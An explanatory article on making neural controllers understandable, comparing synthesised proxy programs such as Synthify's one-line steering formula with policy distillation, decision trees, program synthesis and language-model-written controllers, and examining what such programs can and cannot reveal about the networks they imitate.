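# Explaining neural controllers with synthesised proxy programs, and the limits of such explanations

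## Neural controllers and three ways to make them understandable

A neural controller is a neural network that controls a machine or a simulation of one. At each time step, it takes in measurements of the system's state, such as a car's heading, and outputs a control signal, such as a steering command. Engineers used to write all controllers by hand, and the classic designs are short formulas. A network can outperform these formulas on difficult tasks, but it computes its signal from many thousands of learned numbers, and reading them reveals almost nothing about why the car turned left.

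One way around this is to have a computer search for a short, separate program that imitates the network's outputs, and to read that program instead. This is called a *proxy program*, and anyone who knows school algebra can follow a good one. It is less clear how far an explanation of the program also explains the network.

### A car, a road and a network

*Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems through the Lens of Synthesized Proxy Programs* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents a testing tool called Synthify and illustrates it with a very small self-driving system. The system and the trained network that drives it come from *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu and colleagues, 2019).

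Control engineers call the system being controlled the *plant*. Here the plant is a simulated car on a road with a canal on either side. Two numbers describe its *state*: η, the angle between the car's heading and the road's centreline, and d, the distance from the centreline to the front of the car, with a sign that shows which side of the centreline it is on. The car moves at constant speed, so the controller only decides the steering. The controller is a neural network that takes η and d as inputs and outputs the control signal δ, which sets the steering. A regulator keeps δ between −10 and 10 to prevent violent turns.

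What the car must never do is leave the road, and Shi and colleagues write this as a *safety specification*, a formal statement of what the controlled system must always or never do:

□[0,200] ( |η| < 90° ∧ |d| < 2.0 )

The specification is written in Signal Temporal Logic, a language for requirements on quantities that change over time. The square means "at every moment in the interval" and the wedge means "and". So for 200 time steps, the heading must stay within 90 degrees of the centreline and the car must stay within 2.0 metres of it. A car that drifts to 2.1 metres at step 150 and recovers at step 151 still violates the specification.

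Controller and plant run together in a *closed loop*. Write s for the state (η, d), π for the controller and P for the plant. Then at each step t

δₜ = π(sₜ) and sₜ₊₁ = P(sₜ, δₜ).

Each steering command changes the position from which the network must choose the next one, so a controller partly determines the situations it will face. Whether a command is safe also depends on that position. A hard left is correct near the right-hand canal but disastrous near the left-hand one. Shi and colleagues give much the same reason for testing the whole loop instead of verifying the controller alone. They argue that safety specifications usually concern the plant, and that a controller's outputs do not always show whether the system will be safe.

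### How the network gets its weights

The car's network learned to steer by *reinforcement learning*, a form of training by trial and reward. The learner tries an action, the plant moves to a new state, and a reward function returns a number that scores the result. Over many repetitions the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected total reward, usually written

E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

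where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The rule that maps states to actions is the *policy*. Once training ends, the policy is the controller.

The car's controller came from Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient, an algorithm that trains two networks together. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from a given action in a given state. The actor chooses actions, and training shifts it towards those for which the critic estimates more reward. Only the actor drives the car. It has three hidden layers of 300, 250 and 200 neurons. If every neuron connects to all those in the next layer, as is standard, the actor has about 126,500 adjustable numbers for a function with two inputs and one output.

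The reward does not depend on how legible the controller is, and a high reward does not guarantee that the specification holds. The earlier benchmark has 15 systems, and Shi and colleagues kept the eight whose controllers do not have a perfect safety record, including the car. A developer therefore has a practical reason to find out what this network is doing.

### From the toy to the power grid

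The car is a toy example, but Shi and colleagues also cite Tesla's FSD and NVIDIA DRIVE as neural control outside the laboratory. In these driving systems, a single network turns raw sensor data into control signals. Their own method does not yet extend to such systems. They name images and video as its main limitation, because each extra input adds a variable to the program that the computer has to find.

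*Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2026) trained a neural controller for an offshore wind farm. It has only a handful of numerical inputs, which makes it closer to the toy example. Electricity supply and demand must match at all times, and European grid operators charge or pay producers according to whether their deviations from schedule worsen or relieve the imbalance. A wind farm can respond by cutting its output when the grid has a surplus, but the price for each 15-minute period is known only after the period ends.

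The controller's state has five parts: the latest published price estimate, a forecast of the grid's imbalance, the farm's accumulated deviation, its estimated forecast error, and the minute within the period. Its action is a deviation from the scheduled power output, and its reward is the payment or penalty at the end of the period. The team used Belgian grid data from 2022 and 2023 and measurements from Norther, a 370-megawatt wind farm in the North Sea, training on the first 18 months and testing on the last six. In that test, the neural controller cut imbalance costs by 93 per cent compared with no control, while a price-threshold rule of the kind common in industry cut them by 54 per cent.

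Bruninx and colleagues obtained these results in simulation, using real data, and did not install the controller on a wind farm. They report that operators rarely deploy controllers of this kind, even ones with good results. They attribute this to the controllers being black boxes, since a market expert has to be able to justify each decision to the grid operator and to the owner of the farm.

### Replace it, imitate it or open it up

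The most direct remedy is an *intrinsically interpretable controller*, which is itself a readable formula, program or decision tree. An engineer can train such a controller from the start, or train a network first, fit a readable model to its behaviour and then use that model as the controller. Bruninx and colleagues took the second route, known as policy distillation. Their readable model is an explainable boosting machine, which adds up one curve for each input and some terms for pairs of inputs, so a person can plot and inspect every term.

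Inspecting the terms revealed a flaw. In the full version of the model, the farm's accumulated deviation pushed the power setting further in the same direction. That makes sense while the farm is deliberately holding back power. But the accumulated deviation also includes forecast error, so at other times the rule meant persisting in a mistake regardless of what the grid needed. The team replaced the term with one that responds to the accumulated deviation only when the farm is holding back. The version with expert edits, trained to give more weight to high-value decisions, cut costs by 82 per cent. The full version, before the edits, had cut them by about 89 per cent, so making the model easier to justify reduced the savings.

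An *external-proxy explanation* leaves the network in charge. A developer obtains a proxy program that imitates the network and takes the account of the network's decisions from the proxy. For the self-driving car, Shi and colleagues synthesised a program that amounts to one line:

δ = 0.20706786 · η − 0.31286586 · d − 0.27174068

Three constants stand in for some 126,500 weights. The gain in readability is enormous, and the developer keeps whatever performance the network had.

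Distillation and proxy synthesis are easy to confuse because they can use the same imitation techniques, but they differ in what controls the system afterwards. In distillation, the readable model becomes the controller, so when the wind-farm team changed a term in theirs, the controller's behaviour changed too. If a developer changes a coefficient in the steering program, which is a proxy, the car drives exactly as before because the network still controls it.

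The two uses also differ in how closely the model must imitate the network. The edited wind-farm model accounts for only 57 per cent of the variation in the network's actions (an R² of 0.57). Bruninx and colleagues could accept that figure because their model only has to control the wind farm well, and it does. As an explanation of the network, the same model would leave much of the network's behaviour unaccounted for.

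*Mechanistic interpretability* also leaves the network in control of the car, but the researcher studies the network itself. She looks for the internal computations that produce its outputs and tests each finding by intervention. If she suspects that a certain group of neurons detects the combination "close to the edge and heading outwards", she can suppress that group while the car drives and see whether the sharp corrections near the canal disappear while ordinary steering continues. If so, she has evidence about a cause inside the network. The one-line program could not provide this evidence, because it has no neurons to suppress. However, the method is laborious, and the result may be far harder to read than a line of algebra.

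### The word "interpretability"

The literature's use of "interpretability" and "explainability" can mislead newcomers. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2021) reserves "interpretability" for a property of a model and "explainability" for an operation that someone performs afterwards using a proxy. By these definitions, the wind-farm model is interpretable, while the one-line steering program is a proxy that helps explain the network. Later work tends to cite the survey's journal version (Glanois and colleagues, 2024).

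Glanois and colleagues use "interpretability" to mean, roughly, that the controller was readable to begin with. Mechanistic interpretability does not fit comfortably under either of their terms, "interpretability" or "explainability". Like explainability, it starts from a finished black box, but it examines the box itself rather than a proxy.

Other surveys draw these distinctions differently. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) separates "intrinsic" methods, which build an understandable model directly, from "post-hoc" methods, which create an additional model to explain an existing one. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses "interpretability" for both, including surrogate models, and tests it by whether human users can predict what the model will do. Bruninx and colleagues adopt the Glanois distinction but also require that a domain expert can justify each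 effect in the model. The claim "program synthesis improves interpretability" can therefore be true under one paper's definition and false under another's, even when the papers agree on the facts.

### The claim that proxies explain

Synthify is a tool for *falsification*, the search for inputs that make a controlled system violate its safety specification. This search has to run the system many times, and running the neural network is slow. Synthify therefore replaces the network with a faster proxy program during the search, and uses the real network to check each violation it finds.

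Shi and colleagues make their explanatory claim in section 7.7, on possible applications. They write that proxy programs with simple control logic can "provide explanations for generated control signals by transparently revealing the execution process". Developers can then, they say, better understand the controller's decisions and identify potential vulnerabilities or biases. They take the distinction between interpretability and explainability from the Glanois survey and classify the proxies under explainability.

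The paper presents this claim as a qualitative discussion, which is fair. Its experiments measure how often the tool finds violations, how fast it finds them, and how many different parts of the specification they cover. A further analysis measures how close the proxies' outputs are to those of the networks. None of this work tests whether a developer can predict or diagnose the network's behaviour by reading a program, whether a bias planted in a controller shows up in the proxy, or how a proxy compares with the computations inside the network. The claim may well be right, but the paper's only evidence for it is the closeness of the outputs.

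The tool's success at testing gives little support to the claim that the proxy explains the network. When the proxy leads the search to a false alarm, running the real network reveals the mistake, and only a little computing time is wasted. This check does not catch violations that the proxy causes the search to miss. Explanation has no such check built in. If a developer concludes from the one-line program that the network treats distance from the centreline in a certain way, no later step tests that conclusion against the network, so she would have to devise a test herself.

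The phrase "the execution process" is also somewhat imprecise. Readers can see the program's process, which consists of two multiplications and two additions or subtractions. The network computes its signal through three hidden layers, and the program doesn't make those layers any easier to understand.

Before using the one-line program to justify a belief about the car's controller, a developer has to answer three questions. First, what does the program compute, and what can a reader correctly conclude from its coefficients? Second, does it match the network, by what measure, and in which of the states the car can reach? Third, if it does match, does that explain why the network steers as it does, or could a network that computes its steering in a quite different way have produced the same result?

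## How a proxy program is synthesised from a controller

Synthify found the constants in the steering program by trial and error. It fixes a template for the program in advance, runs the program alongside the network, and adjusts the constants until the two outputs are close. It only needs to be able to run the network, not to see inside it. Readers should know these steps because the finished program reflects both the network and the template.

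### A template with blanks

Programmers call an unfinished program with gaps in it a *sketch*. A person writes the parts she has already decided on, and a synthesiser searches for something to put in the gaps. In Synthify every gap is a number. For a controller with n inputs x₁ … xₙ and m outputs y₁ … yₘ, the sketch has m lines, and line i reads

yᵢ = θ[i,1] · x₁ + θ[i,2] · x₂ + … + θ[i,n] · xₙ + θ[i,n+1]

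Each line has one coefficient per input plus a constant term, so a program with n inputs and m outputs has m × (n + 1) numbers to find. The car has two inputs and one output, so its program has three.

Shi and colleagues say they chose the linear form for simplicity and efficiency. A neural network applies nonlinear functions to its signals, but the sketch allows neither nonlinear functions nor "if" statements. The steering program must therefore respond to one extra degree of heading in the same way in the middle of the road and at the edge of the canal, whether or not the network does. Because the sketch forces the program to be linear, a reader can't infer anything about the network from that linearity.

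The number of blanks depends on the number of inputs and outputs, not the size of the network. Shi and colleagues also tried Synthify on three larger networks, including one for the same car, and the sketch for that car still has three blanks. But their simulated platoon of eight cars has 15 inputs and 8 outputs, so its proxy has 8 × 16 = 128 coefficients. That program still runs fast, but few people would find it easy to read.

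### Filling in the blanks

Synthify finds the numbers with an *evolution strategy*, a method that tries random variations on its current guess and shifts the guess towards the variations that score well. The steps are:

1. Start from random coefficients θ.
2. Draw 25 random sets of changes to the coefficients, then add the exact opposite of each, which makes a population of 50. If one set raises the weight on heading by 0.1, its mirror image lowers it by 0.1.
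3. For each set of changes Nᵢ, run the control system with the altered program and with the network, and measure the distance Rᵢ between their outputs.
4. Standardise the distances: subtract their mean and divide by their standard deviation.
5. Update the coefficients by θ ← θ + (α / pσ) · Σ NᵢRᵢ, where p is the population size, α is the learning rate (0.05) and σ is the standard deviation of the noise (0.1).
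6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 a hundred times with the same changes, then draw new ones. Stop when the distance falls below 0.1, or after 100 such rounds.

The mirrored pairs show which way to change a coefficient, as derivatives do in ordinary training, but without any differentiation. If raising a coefficient narrows the gap and lowering it widens the gap, the coefficient should be raised.

Step 5 has a sign error as Shi and colleagues print it. Suppose a car's network multiplies the heading by 0.5 and the program's current coefficient is 0.3. Changes of +0.1 and −0.1 give coefficients of 0.4 and 0.2. At a heading of 1, their outputs miss the network's by 0.1 and 0.3, and standardising turns these distances into −1 and +1. The sum is 0.1 × (−1) + (−0.1) × (+1) = −0.2. With a population of two, α / pσ is 0.25, so the coefficient moves from 0.3 to 0.25, further from the network's 0.5. If Rᵢ is the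 *negative* distance, the coefficient moves to 0.35 instead, which is closer. The paper's proxies end up fairly close to their networks, so the software presumably uses the negative distance and only the printed version is wrong.

The printed algorithm also adds standard normal noise to the coefficients without multiplying it by σ, whereas the usual version of the method multiplies it first. A typical change to a coefficient would then be about 1.0, several times larger than any number in the steering program. Both points matter to anyone rebuilding Synthify from the paper.

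With these settings, the search can make up to 10,000 updates and score up to half a million candidates. Synthesis took 9.1 seconds on average across the eight benchmark systems, which suggests that the threshold usually ends the search early. For a fixed list of states, least-squares regression would find the best linear coefficients in a single calculation. A trial-and-error search is more useful when the program controls the system, because its coefficients then affect which states the system reaches.

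For the car, the search filled the three blanks with 0.20706786 for η, −0.31286586 for d and −0.27174068 for the constant term, which gives the steering program.

A second run would start from different random numbers and could stop at a somewhat different program, since anything under the threshold will do.

### Refinement after a false alarm

A false alarm, which Shi and colleagues call a *spurious* violation, occurs when the car leaves the road when the proxy steers it but not when the network does from the same starting state. Synthify uses each spurious violation to correct the program.

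The correction uses the same evolution strategy, but it begins with the current coefficients instead of random ones and lowers the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.001. It compares the two controllers from the starting state that produced the spurious violation. Synthify applies the correction only once per spurious violation, because a program tuned too closely to one starting state could get worse elsewhere. Shi and colleagues took the idea from formal verification, where engineers refine a simplified model whenever it produces a false counterexample.

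Refinement took only 1.4 seconds out of an average total of 97, and when Shi and colleagues switched it off, the share of trials that found a real violation fell from 100 to 87.5 per cent.

However, refinement does not address crashes that the proxy causes the search to miss, because only false alarms trigger corrections. The refined program may crash less often where the network is safe, but it can still look safer than the network elsewhere.

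### Letting the proxy drive while it learns

Shi and colleagues describe the comparison in step 3 only briefly. The system starts from a random state and the tool collects the states that follow, but they do not specify whose commands move the car. Researchers who fit decision trees to networks have worked out why this matters a good deal.

Suppose a developer lets the network drive for an hour and records every state and steering command. The network mostly keeps the car near the centreline, so the recording contains few states near the canal. She then fits a proxy to the recording and lets the proxy drive. It makes a small error and the car drifts to the right. The proxy now has to steer from a position the recording barely covers, so its next error may well be bigger.

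If a proxy makes a mistake with probability 0.001 at each step in familiar states, and never recovers from its first mistake, it will spend about 19 of 200 steps in error on average. A proxy that makes mistakes at the same rate but recovers immediately will spend 0.2 steps in error. In general, over T steps with error rate ε, the expected number of steps in error grows roughly as εT² without recovery (while εT is small) and as εT with immediate recovery.

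The standard remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The developer first fits a proxy, or "student", to a recording of the network. Then she runs the student as the controller and records the states it reaches. She runs the network on each of those states to get the command it would have given. She adds the new pairs to the old ones, fits the student again to the whole collection, and repeats. After a few rounds, the data include the states that the student's errors lead to, each paired with the network's command.

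Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) built a tool called VIPER on this loop, in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. Its student is a decision tree, a series of threshold questions such as "is d greater than 1.2?" that ends in an action. VIPER also gives some states more weight than others. The weight is the difference between the value of the best action in a state and the value of the worst one, by the network's own estimates:

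weight(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the network's estimate of the reward after taking action a in state s, and V(s) is its estimate if it acts as usual. A state gets little weight if every action leads to much the same result. The wind-farm model similarly gave extra weight to high-value decisions.

Unlike Synthify, VIPER therefore needs the network's value estimates as well as its commands. The weighting also suits control better than explanation. Bastani and colleagues wanted a tree that was good enough to replace the network and simple enough to verify, so errors in low-stakes states were harmless for their purpose. But a developer who wants to know why the network did something odd on an empty road may find that the tree is wrong there.

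Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) note in *DiPRL* that most decision-tree methods in reinforcement learning rely on imitation and can suffer from a "distillation gap", a loss of performance when the network is converted to a tree. A tree that ends in fixed actions also has to approximate a smooth steering signal with steps.

### Searching for the structure as well

In Synthify, a person chooses the structure of the program and the computer supplies the numbers. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) have the computer search for the structure too. They first train a neural network, then use it to guide a local search through possible programs.

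The search needs a grammar, a set of rules for what counts as a program. In the small grammar that Hu and colleagues use, a program is either an action or has the form "if condition then action else program". Because the last slot is itself a program, the rule can apply repeatedly to produce a chain of cases. A local search starts with some program, changes one piece of it as the grammar allows, scores the result and repeats the process. In continuous control, the conditions also contain numbers, which a separate optimiser has to set.

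Such a program can have one rule for the middle of the road and another for the edge, which the Synthify sketch does not allow, but finding it requires a much larger search. Hu and colleagues call local search inefficient because it discards the experience gathered while scoring each candidate.

Their own alternative is to train a weighted blend of many programs by gradient descent, the way one trains a network. But a blend is not readable, so at some point the developer has to pick one program out of it. An earlier method picked the most probable program halfway through training. In a simulated task where a four-legged robot walks to random goals, performance dropped at that moment and never recovered. Hu and colleagues add a penalty on the blend's entropy H, a measure of how widely the weight is spread, so that the blend shrinks towards a single program as training goes on. If the most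 probable program has weight p_max, then

discarded weight = 1 − p_max ≤ 1 − e^(−H) ≤ H

so a small entropy guarantees that little weight is lost when the developer picks.

### Programs from recordings

A developer may have a recording of a controller's behaviour but no way to run the controller on new states. *Explaining Transition Systems through Program Induction* (Penkov and Ramamoorthy, 2017) presents the π-machine, which is designed to work from such recordings. It produces short programs in the style of LISP, a language whose programs are built from nested functions.

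Their test subject was a deep Q-network, a network that estimates the value of each available action, which had learned to play the Atari game Pong. They asked how it positions its paddle to hit the ball. They recorded one game and used a ready-made detector to extract the positions of the ball and both paddles from each frame. The π-machine then looked for a program that minimises

error in the actions + complexity

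where complexity is 10 times the depth of the program, plus 5 times the number of free constants, plus the number of variables. It starts with an empty program. Gradient descent tunes whatever constants there are. Then the machine finds the part of the program to which the error is most sensitive, replaces it with a small function call, and tunes again. The only functions on offer were addition, subtraction and scaling. The best program took 38 rounds of about three seconds each.

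The second-best program moves the paddle in proportion to its vertical distance from the ball. The best one is nearly the same, but its coefficient on the paddle's position is slightly larger than the one on the ball's. Penkov and Ramamoorthy interpret this as damping and conclude that the network has learned the dynamics of its paddle. A small difference between two fitted constants in a program drawn from a single game is weak evidence for that conclusion.

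When the program played, it averaged 11.1 over 100 games, against 18.9 for the network. Penkov and Ramamoorthy attribute the gap to the detector, which does not capture everything the network extracts from the picture. The gap could also arise because addition, subtraction and scaling cannot express much beyond a linear formula. No experiment in the paper separates these two possible causes.

The same system recovered the correct equations of motion for a simulated pendulum and a simulated oscillator. The data in both cases came from a short law, and there is no guarantee that a trained network's behaviour follows one.

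*Formal XAI via Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, by Bjørner, Judson and colleagues, also works from samples but is stricter, requiring its "mimic program" to give exactly the same answer as the network on every sample. The developer supplies the samples and a grammar, and an automated solver proposes and checks candidate programs until one fits. The program is not guaranteed to match the network on other inputs.

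They tested the idea on classifiers, not controllers. One network, with 34,000 parameters, distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. Programs that matched it on 100 images took an average of 19 seconds to find and compared only 13 pixels, whereas ordinary decision trees fitted to the same images needed 51. Over ten runs, programs built from 40 images agreed with the network on an average of about 90 per cent of other images, although each check used only ten images.

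In a small example from the paper with three images, one valid program answers "7" if a certain pixel in the fourth column is darker than either of two others in that column. Another valid program uses two pixels in the second column and none in the fourth. Bjørner and colleagues present this as an advantage, since adding samples need not make the program longer. But it is a problem for someone who wants to know which pixels the network uses, because both programs fit the samples perfectly while using different parts of the image.

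Exact agreement would also be hard to require for the car. A classifier gives one of a few answers, but a steering command has many decimal places, and a short program will almost never match all of them. The developer would have to accept answers within some tolerance, so she would again need a distance like Synthify's.

### Code written by language models

Large language models can write a program directly from a description of behaviour, without a hand-made grammar. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, use this to predict what an agent will do next. Their system, ROTE, gives a language model a record of what the agent observed and did, and the model writes many candidate Python programs that might account for the agent's behaviour.

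ROTE then weighs the candidates by Bayes' rule. For a program λ and a record h of observations oᵢ and actions aᵢ,

p(λ | h) ∝ p(λ) · Π p(aᵢ | oᵢ, λ)

A program predicts one action at each step. ROTE gives that action probability 1 − ε and splits ε equally among the others. With five possible actions and ε = 0.1, a correct prediction contributes a factor of 0.9 and a wrong one a factor of 0.025, so each wrong prediction makes a program 36 times less credible relative to one that predicted the step correctly. Jha and colleagues also favour short programs. The result is a weighted set of programs rather than a single answer, so the developer can see when two quite different programs fit the record equally well.

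ROTE predicted actions up to 50 per cent more accurately than the competing methods. It was tested on hand-written routines in a grid world, a language-model agent running a simulated household robot, and human players. None of these is much like the car's network, which has to produce a precise number at every step. Jha and colleagues also instruct the language model that writes the programs to assume that the agent follows simple deterministic rules, even when it doesn't. This is a sensible way to get good predictions, but the script-like form of the programs is therefore no evidence that the agent works from a script.

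### Imitating a controller or doing the task afresh

All the programs described so far, apart from those of Hu and colleagues, are based on an existing agent or model. A computer can also write a readable controller from scratch, using only a measure of how well the controller does its job. The result may look just like a proxy.

Consider a standard exercise in which a cart has to balance a pole. Hu and colleagues' method produced this controller for it: push left if

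−0.16 − 0.31·f₀ − 2.1·f₁ − 6.6·f₂ − 2.3·f₃ > 0

and otherwise push right. The four variables are the position and velocity of the cart and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. The program earns the maximum score. Synthify's benchmark contains a cart and pole as well, with four inputs and one output, so the proxy for that system also consists of five numbers in a linear formula. But the proxy's numbers come from a comparison with a particular network, and Hu and colleagues' come from the reward. Theirs is a good controller that anyone can read. It does not explain any network, because no network was involved.

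The programs in *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) are a harder test of the distinction because they are so easy to mistake for explanations. A language model writes a Python controller for a game, then revises it using a record of the controller's play and score. The model receives no demonstrations or description of the game's dynamics. In Pong, one version moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and scored −8. The record showed the paddle arriving late. The next version aimed for the height the ball would reach five time steps later and scored +18.

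This program is clearer than the π-machine's, and it plays well. It has comments in plain English, but they are not entirely reliable. One works through a ten-step forecast, while the code below it looks five steps ahead. Ahmed and colleagues also trained neural networks on the same games, but they used them for comparison and did not require the program to match their behaviour. The program therefore shows how Pong can be won, not how a network plays it. For a developer who wants to understand a Pong network, the π-machine's program is a candidate explanation despite its weaker score, because its constants depend on what a network did.

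For simulated robots the resemblance to Synthify is closer still. The language model writes a list of terms that might be useful, such as forward speed or the tilt of the body, and the controller is a weighted sum of them:

action = clip( W · φ(state, time) )

where φ is the list of terms, W is a table of weights, and "clip" keeps the result within the permitted range. A random search finds W by perturbing the weights and keeping what works. Synthify also finds the weights of a linear formula by random perturbation. The difference that counts here is the score. Ahmed and colleagues score a candidate by the reward it earns, and Synthify scores it by its distance from the network. An engineer could turn either method into the other's kind by replacing that one function.

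| Source | What the method needs from the agent or model it imitates | What it scores | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Outputs on demand | Distance between outputs | One linear formula per output |
| Bastani and colleagues | Outputs on demand, value estimates | Agreement, weighted by stakes | Decision tree |
| Verma and colleagues | A trained network to direct the search | Candidate programs, with the network as guide | Program with branches |
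| Penkov and Ramamoorthy | A recording | Error in actions, plus complexity | Short functional program |
| Bjørner and colleagues | Sample inputs and outputs | Exact agreement on the samples | Nested if-then-else program |
| Jha and colleagues | A recording | Probability of the recorded actions, brevity | Weighted set of Python programs |
| Hu and colleagues | Nothing | Reward | If-else program |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Nothing | Reward | Python program, or weighted terms |

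A controller written from scratch can also become a candidate explanation of a network, like any proxy, if a developer compares the two across many states and finds that they agree. Until she makes the comparison, she has no reason to think that the controller describes the network, because two controllers can both keep a car on the road while steering quite differently.

### Controllers that see pictures

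Synthify struggles with images and video because its sketch needs a coefficient for every input number. A small 84-by-84-pixel greyscale image has 7,056 input numbers, so a program with a single output would have 7,057 coefficients, compared with three in the car's program. This makes the search much harder, and even if it succeeded, nobody could learn much from reading the resulting program.

Shi and colleagues suggest two ways round this. A developer could compress the images with a technique such as t-SNE, which maps complex data points so that similar ones lie close together, and then synthesise a program over the map coordinates. Or she could drop the linear sketch and train a small neural network as the proxy. Both options might well speed up testing, which is Synthify's purpose, but they do little to explain the controller. The axes of a t-SNE map have no plain meaning, so a reader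 learns nothing from "0.4 times the first coordinate", and a small neural network is another black box.

Bjørner and colleagues work directly on pixels, but only with a very restricted grammar and a choice between two digits. Their solver's running time increases steeply as they add images.

The more common solution is to put a detector in front of the program. Penkov and Ramamoorthy did this for Pong, and Ahmed and colleagues use software that turns each Atari frame into a list of objects with positions and velocities. The program then has a few meaningful inputs and can be short again, but it covers only what happens after perception. Suppose a camera-driven version of the car mistakes a shadow for the edge of the road and swerves. A proxy that receives the road's true position from a detector has no information about the shadow, so it can reproduce the mistake only by accident, and a developer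 who relies on it may look for the fault in the steering.

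## What can be read from a simple program

Whether a program is transparent depends on what a reader can do with it, even if it fits on one line like the steering program. Ringer and Tokic (2026) write in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* that policies should be compact enough to read and simulate, which means working out the output by hand. A developer will usually also want to see how much each input contributed, answer "what if" questions, and find where the action changes. A program is transparent to her if she can do all four in a reasonable time. She may well be able to do some of these tasks but not others.

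### Four tasks on the steering program

Rounded to three decimals, the steering program is

δ = 0.207 · η − 0.313 · d − 0.272

If the angle η is 0.5 and the distance d is 1.0, the three terms are about 0.104, −0.313 and −0.272, which sum to −0.481. This sum is the whole computation, so anyone can check it with a pocket calculator.

The terms also show that distance lowers the output most, the constant lowers it nearly as much, and the angle raises it a little. The inputs do not interact, so an extra unit of distance lowers the output by 0.313 whatever the angle. The constant lowers the output by the same amount in every state, even when the car is pointing straight along the centreline. The program alone does not show whether the network has a similar offset.

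"What if" questions are just as easy to answer. If the distance were 0.5 instead of 1.0, the output would rise by 0.156 to about −0.325. But these answers cover only one time step. To find out whether the car would have stayed on the road if it had started half a metre nearer the centreline, the developer would have to run the program and the plant together for up to 200 steps, because the answer depends on the closed loop.

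To find where the steering changes direction, she sets δ to zero. With the angle fixed at 0.5, the output changes sign at a distance of −0.54: it is positive below that value and negative above it. For any angle, the boundary is the straight line

d = 0.662 · η − 0.869

so she can draw the program's entire steering rule as a line on a sheet of graph paper.

Shi and colleagues state the safety limit on the angle in degrees but do not give the unit of the angle in the program, and the relative influence of angle and distance depends on that unit. If η is in radians, the 90-degree limit is about 1.57, so within the safe range the angle term never exceeds 0.33, while the distance term can reach 0.63. Distance then has about twice the influence. If η is in degrees, the angle term can reach 18.6, about thirty times the largest distance term. The program's output would also exceed the regulator's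 limit of 10 whenever the angle passed about 50 degrees on the centreline, which could never happen within the safe range if η were in radians.

A reader therefore needs more than a short formula. In *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams*, Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues (2025) say that an explainable representation should let people relate its decisions to the system's real states. Without the unit, the steering program only partly does this.

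Every statement so far is about the program. The network's output may also change sign at −0.54, but this is only a guess until someone runs the network there.

### When the program has branches

A program with "if" statements can still be short, but some of the four tasks become harder. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, give an example from factory scheduling, where the program repeatedly chooses a rule of thumb for assigning jobs to machines:

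if 1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0, favour the job with the most work remaining;

else if −1.11 − 0.24·LD + 1.66·AM + 1.35·AO − 1.98·JD + 1.46·ST > 0, favour the job with the fewest operations remaining;

else favour the shortest processing time.

The five inputs summarise the factory's state. AM, for example, is the share of machines that are free, and ST describes the balance of the shortest remaining operation times. The program was learned directly from the task, so it is not a proxy for any network.

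The output is still easy to compute. If all five inputs equal 0.5, the first sum is 0.235 and the program favours the job with the most work remaining. If ST rises to 0.7, the first sum falls to −0.133, the second is 0.307, and the program switches to the job with the fewest operations remaining.

It is harder to say what each input contributes. More free machines lower the first sum and raise the second, which may change the chosen rule or have no effect, depending on the other four inputs. The effect of free machines therefore has no single description, unlike the effect of distance in the steering program. The boundary between two rules is also now a surface in five dimensions, too many to plot on graph paper.

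### From 418 megabytes to three nodes

Much larger controllers can sometimes be reduced to a readable form. *dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that converts a controller stored as a table into a decision tree. The paper's main example is a cruise control that must never let its car hit the one in front and, as a secondary aim, should keep the gap small. The controller's inputs are the speeds of the two cars and the distance between them, and it can decelerate, stay in neutral or accelerate.

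This controller is a table, not a neural network. A synthesis tool called Uppaal Stratego computed it from a mathematical model of the two cars. The table has 300,000 lines and takes up 418 megabytes. It is *permissive*, meaning that it lists every safe action for each state.

| Form of the cruise-control strategy | Size | Keeps every permitted action? |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 300,000 lines | Yes |
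| Binary decision diagram, which tests single bits of the encoded state | 1,448 nodes | Yes |
| Decision tree with standard tests | 987 nodes | Yes |
| Decision tree with tests taken from the equations of motion | 11 nodes | Yes |
| Determinised decision tree | 3 nodes | No |

The three-node tree comes from *determinisation*, which discards some of the permitted actions. If C(s) is the set of actions that the table permits in state s, a determinised controller C′ has to satisfy

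∅ ≠ C′(s) ⊆ C(s)

so it keeps at least one permitted action in every state and never adds a new one. Normally the tree builder goes on splitting the states into groups until every state in a group permits exactly the same actions. With determinisation, it can stop as soon as the states in a group have one action in common. In the cruise-control model, wherever it is safe to accelerate it is also safe to decelerate, except at minimum speed. Nearly all the states therefore have deceleration in common, and one question is enough to sort them.

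The resulting controller slows down until it reaches minimum speed. It is safe, since every action it takes was in the original table, but it does nothing to get close to the car in front. Determinisation removed that secondary aim, along with all the information about when accelerating is safe. A reader can do all four tasks on the three-node tree in seconds, but a reader who took the tree as an explanation of the original strategy would wrongly conclude that the strategy never speeds up.

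Determinisation always preserves safety guarantees, but it can break other guarantees. Ashok and colleagues point out that if the aim is to reach a destination eventually, determinisation might keep an action that leaves the system where it is and discard the one that makes progress.

The 11-node tree keeps every permitted action. Its tests come from the equation for the gap after t seconds,

d_new = d + (v_f − v_o) · t + 0.5 · (a_f − a_o) · t²

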